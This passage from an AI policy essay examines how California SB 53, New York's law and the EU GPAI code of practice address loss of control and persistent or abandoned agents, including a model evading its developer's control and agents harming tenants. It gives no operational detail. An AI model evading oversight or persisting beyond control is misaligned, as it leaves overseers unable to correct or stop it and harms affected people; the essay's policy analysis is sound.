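| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of models with systemic risk, if they sign | Providers monitor a model until they withdraw it from the market |

California's law addresses loss of control. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But the definition covers only the risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that wrongly files to evict forty tenants would fall far below that threshold. The amended New York law, set out in the New York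 State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition. It also requires renewal every two years, but only of a company's paperwork, including its ownership and contact details, so it doesn't limit how long an agent runs.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to addressing persistence because it lists long-horizon planning, autonomous operation and self-replication as possible sources of risk. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has no separate rule for abandoned agents. The code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but companies can use it to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that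 only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems require human oversight, but whether they apply depends on a system's purpose, not on how long it has been running.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's law and the EU code put obligations on developers. New York's law does too. A hobbyist who downloads a model and leaves an agent running on it hasn't trained a model, so the California and New York duties don't apply. The EU code's monitoring stops when the provider withdraws the model, but the downloaded copies keep working.

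Operators still have to obey ordinary law. Toner and colleagues explain that negligence, contract and agency law (the rules for people who act on another's behalf) can all apply to AI agents, though courts have yet to settle many details. A tenant could therefore sue the housing association over a wrongful eviction. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and with an untethered agent there is no one to sue. SB 53 doesn't change this. The office of the California state senator who wrote it confirms that it creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

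### The case against strict limits

People are often paying for persistence. An assistant that remembers a patient's medicines for five years may notice a dangerous combination that a recently reset one would miss. Zhu and Cai acknowledge that requiring confirmation for every action can remove the value of delegating, and Toner and colleagues make a similar point about keeping a person involved at each step.

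Strict limits can also increase risk if they push people towards less restricted software. Suppose an agent with moderate limits has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, one with strict limits has a 1% chance, and an unrestricted one that people run at home has a 5% chance. If a fraction f of users respond to strict limits by switching to the unrestricted agent, the average risk is

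1% × (1 − f) + 5% × f,

which is higher than 2% once more than a quarter of them switch. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how many people would switch. OpenClaw is already available to anyone who finds the limits on commercial products annoying, so the possibility is real.

*On the Loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects more broadly that self-sustaining agents are inevitable, that no regulation, including a ban on open models, will solve the problem, and that people may want more open-weight models to defend themselves with. The essay is right that nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a rule can reduce harm without stopping every agent.

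Developers' safeguards don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model with a home-made scaffold. Limits imposed by the outside services an agent needs are harder to avoid. If a bank issues payment credentials that expire after 60 days, they expire for an agent using a downloaded model on a home computer as well as for one in a company's data centre.
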